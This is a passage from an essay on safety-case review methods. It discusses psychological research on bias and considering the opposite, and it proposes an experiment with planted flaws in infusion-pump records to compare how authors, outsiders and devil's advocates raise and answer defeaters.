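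Peter Ladkin, who disputed that confirmation bias is the problem, asked Rae why "DERs" in civil aviation didn't suffer badly from it. DERs are engineers whom the American regulator authorises to approve designs on its behalf, often while they work for the manufacturer. His question is a fair challenge to the assumption that insiders can't judge their own company's work. But he offered no measurements, and a good safety record could be due to strict standards and long experience with similar aircraft, neither of which a new kind of system has.

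### Experiments on considering the opposite

Psychologists have tested some of the mental steps that defeaters require. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) start from an observation by Francis Bacon, whose principle of induction also underlies eliminative argumentation. They propose that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs.

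Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people interpret new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, they induced participants to consider the opposite, which they present as a way to correct biased judgement.

This is similar to authors writing their own defeaters, because the same person holds a belief and looks for reasons to doubt it. It gives some support to QNX's practice of asking why the product might *not* be safe. But reading evidence on a social issue is a much smaller task than writing a safety case. The participants didn't have to find an unlisted hazard in hundreds of pages, or keep questioning a product their employer wanted to sell. People who weigh the available evidence more fairly may also still fail to notice what is missing from it.

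Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number that someone has just seen. They tested experts in a real-world setting, which makes their result more relevant to engineers in one respect. The number influenced the experts less when they listed arguments against it. A second study found that the effects of anchoring and of considering the opposite were additive, which suggests that the arguments shift an estimate away from the original number without removing that number's influence.

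A safety case contains many estimates of this kind. If the team writes in a draft that it is 95% confident in the hazard list, a reviewer who first lists reasons for doubt may choose a lower figure that is still too close to 95%. Asking the reviewer for an estimate before showing the team's figure would avoid the anchor. This is easy to do with an outsider, but the authors already know their own figure.

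After a doubt is written down, someone has to judge whether the answer to it is good enough. The evidence is less favourable to the case's authors on this task. In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), people spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and consequently judged them weaker than arguments they already agreed with.

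An author who believes the keypad is safe may therefore treat a defeater more harshly than the claim it attacks. The author might find three problems with the objection that nurses are untypical, but accept the usage logs without checking them. This bias is hard to see in the finished case because a determined refutation looks like careful work.

The same bias could make a sceptical outsider useful. Someone who suspects the system is dangerous would presumably examine the safety claims for longer and try harder to refute them. They might also be too quick to accept weak objections, so people who know the system still need to answer their doubts. A devil's advocate who privately thinks the system is safe has the wrong bias, and would tend to see the weaknesses in each objection before raising it.

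Together, the experiments give some support to having authors write down as many doubts as they can and having someone else decide when a doubt is closed. In Assurance 2.0, this could be a rule that nobody may mark a defeater as refuted or addressed if they wrote the claim it attacks. The rule would take some reviewing time but wouldn't require a counter-case. The support is indirect because none of the researchers tested such a rule or studied people who had months to reconsider.

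These experiments don't test a devil's advocate in a group either. Management researchers have studied that role since at least the 1980s as a way of improving group decisions. The role may lead to a better decision in a meeting, but a safety case needs the objection to remain visible for months afterwards, through changes of staff and design. Colleagues may also discount the objections because they know the person has to make them, but the role lets someone say what others are thinking without seeming disloyal. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the person believes the objections and whether the chair takes them seriously.

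### A direct test

None of the experiments above compares writing defeaters into the case with using a separate devil's advocate. DeepMind's case allows only a crude comparison. The outsiders added as many defeaters as the authors had noted, but they had read the authors' list first and had a different amount of time, so the counts don't show which group searched better.

A direct test would need a product with known flaws, and teams that all get the same number of hours. It could work like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

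1. The experimenters take an infusion pump with complete design and test records and plant 20 flaws. Five are invalid pieces of evidence, such as a test of an old version. Five are results that don't support what the records conclude from them, five are faults in the pump itself, and five are hazards that they delete from the hazard list.
2. They add ten decoys, which look suspicious but are sound.
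3. Teams of engineers spend 200 hours each writing a safety case from these records. They earn a bonus if an assessor accepts it, so that they have a reason to want it to succeed.
4. The experimenters assign each case at random to one of the four arrangements or to an ordinary review.
5. Every group gets 80 hours for raising and answering objections, including the time outsiders need to read the case.
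6. Someone rewrites all the objections in the same format, so the people who score them can't tell which arrangement produced them.

All groups should be able to question staff as well as read documents, because a test limited to documents would miss problems like the one QNX's programmers mentioned only when asked.

The arrangements differ in more than one respect, so some comparisons would be more informative than others.

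| Comparison | What mainly differs |
|---|---|
| Authors' defeaters and outsiders' defeaters | Who raises the doubts |
| Outsiders' defeaters and a counter-case by outsiders | Whether the objections go into the case or a separate argument |
| A devil's advocate in meetings and an ordinary review | Whether someone has the job of objecting |
| Authors' defeaters and an ordinary review | Whether the authors have to write down and answer their own doubts |

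The scorers would count the planted flaws each group found and, separately, the flaws somebody corrected. Writing a counter-case might reveal more flaws, while writing defeaters into the case might lead to more corrections, because the authors must respond to the defeaters before finishing. The scorers should also report results for each of the four kinds of flaw. If authors do as well as outsiders at spotting bad evidence but miss most of the deleted hazards, that would support the worry about shared framing.

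An objection to a decoy should count as a false alarm, but an objection to a real flaw that the experimenters didn't plant should not, so independent specialists would have to check any objection that isn't on the list. The scorers should also distinguish a flaw in the argument from a fault in the pump. A reviewer who shows that a test report is out of date has found a real gap in the case even if the pump works perfectly, but if the reviewer then concludes that the pump is dangerous, that is a false alarm.

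These counts matter because the arrangement that finds the most flaws may waste the most time. Suppose outsiders find 12 planted flaws and raise 40 false alarms, while authors find nine and raise 10. If each false alarm takes three hours to answer, finding the three extra flaws adds 90 hours of work. That would be worthwhile for a morphine pump but perhaps not for a heating pad. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that excessive conservatism can lead to good systems being rejected, so the experiment should include some pumps without planted faults and record how often an assessor rejects them.

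The number of teams is the main obstacle. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a rough formula is

*teams per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²*

The standard deviation measures how much the number of flaws found varies between teams in the same group. If it is three, and the experimenters want to detect a difference of three flaws between groups, they need 16 teams per group, or 80 teams for five groups. At 280 hours per team, that is 22,400 hours, or about 13 years of work for one person. Detecting a difference of 1.5 flaws would take four times as many teams.

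A first experiment could be limited to comparing authors' defeaters with outsiders', which would take 32 teams and about five person-years. Students would be cheaper than working engineers, but they would know less about pumps and might not care much whether their case succeeded. Such indifference would be a particular problem because attachment to the system is supposed to make authors poor critics of it.

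The experimenters could test the value of the written record with little extra work. Six months later, they would give each case and its record of objections to new engineers, along with a change to the pump such as a larger screen. The engineers would have a day to decide which old doubts the change reopens. If engineers with defeaters in the case found more of these doubts than engineers with minutes or a separate counter-case, that would support one of the main arguments for putting doubts in the case.
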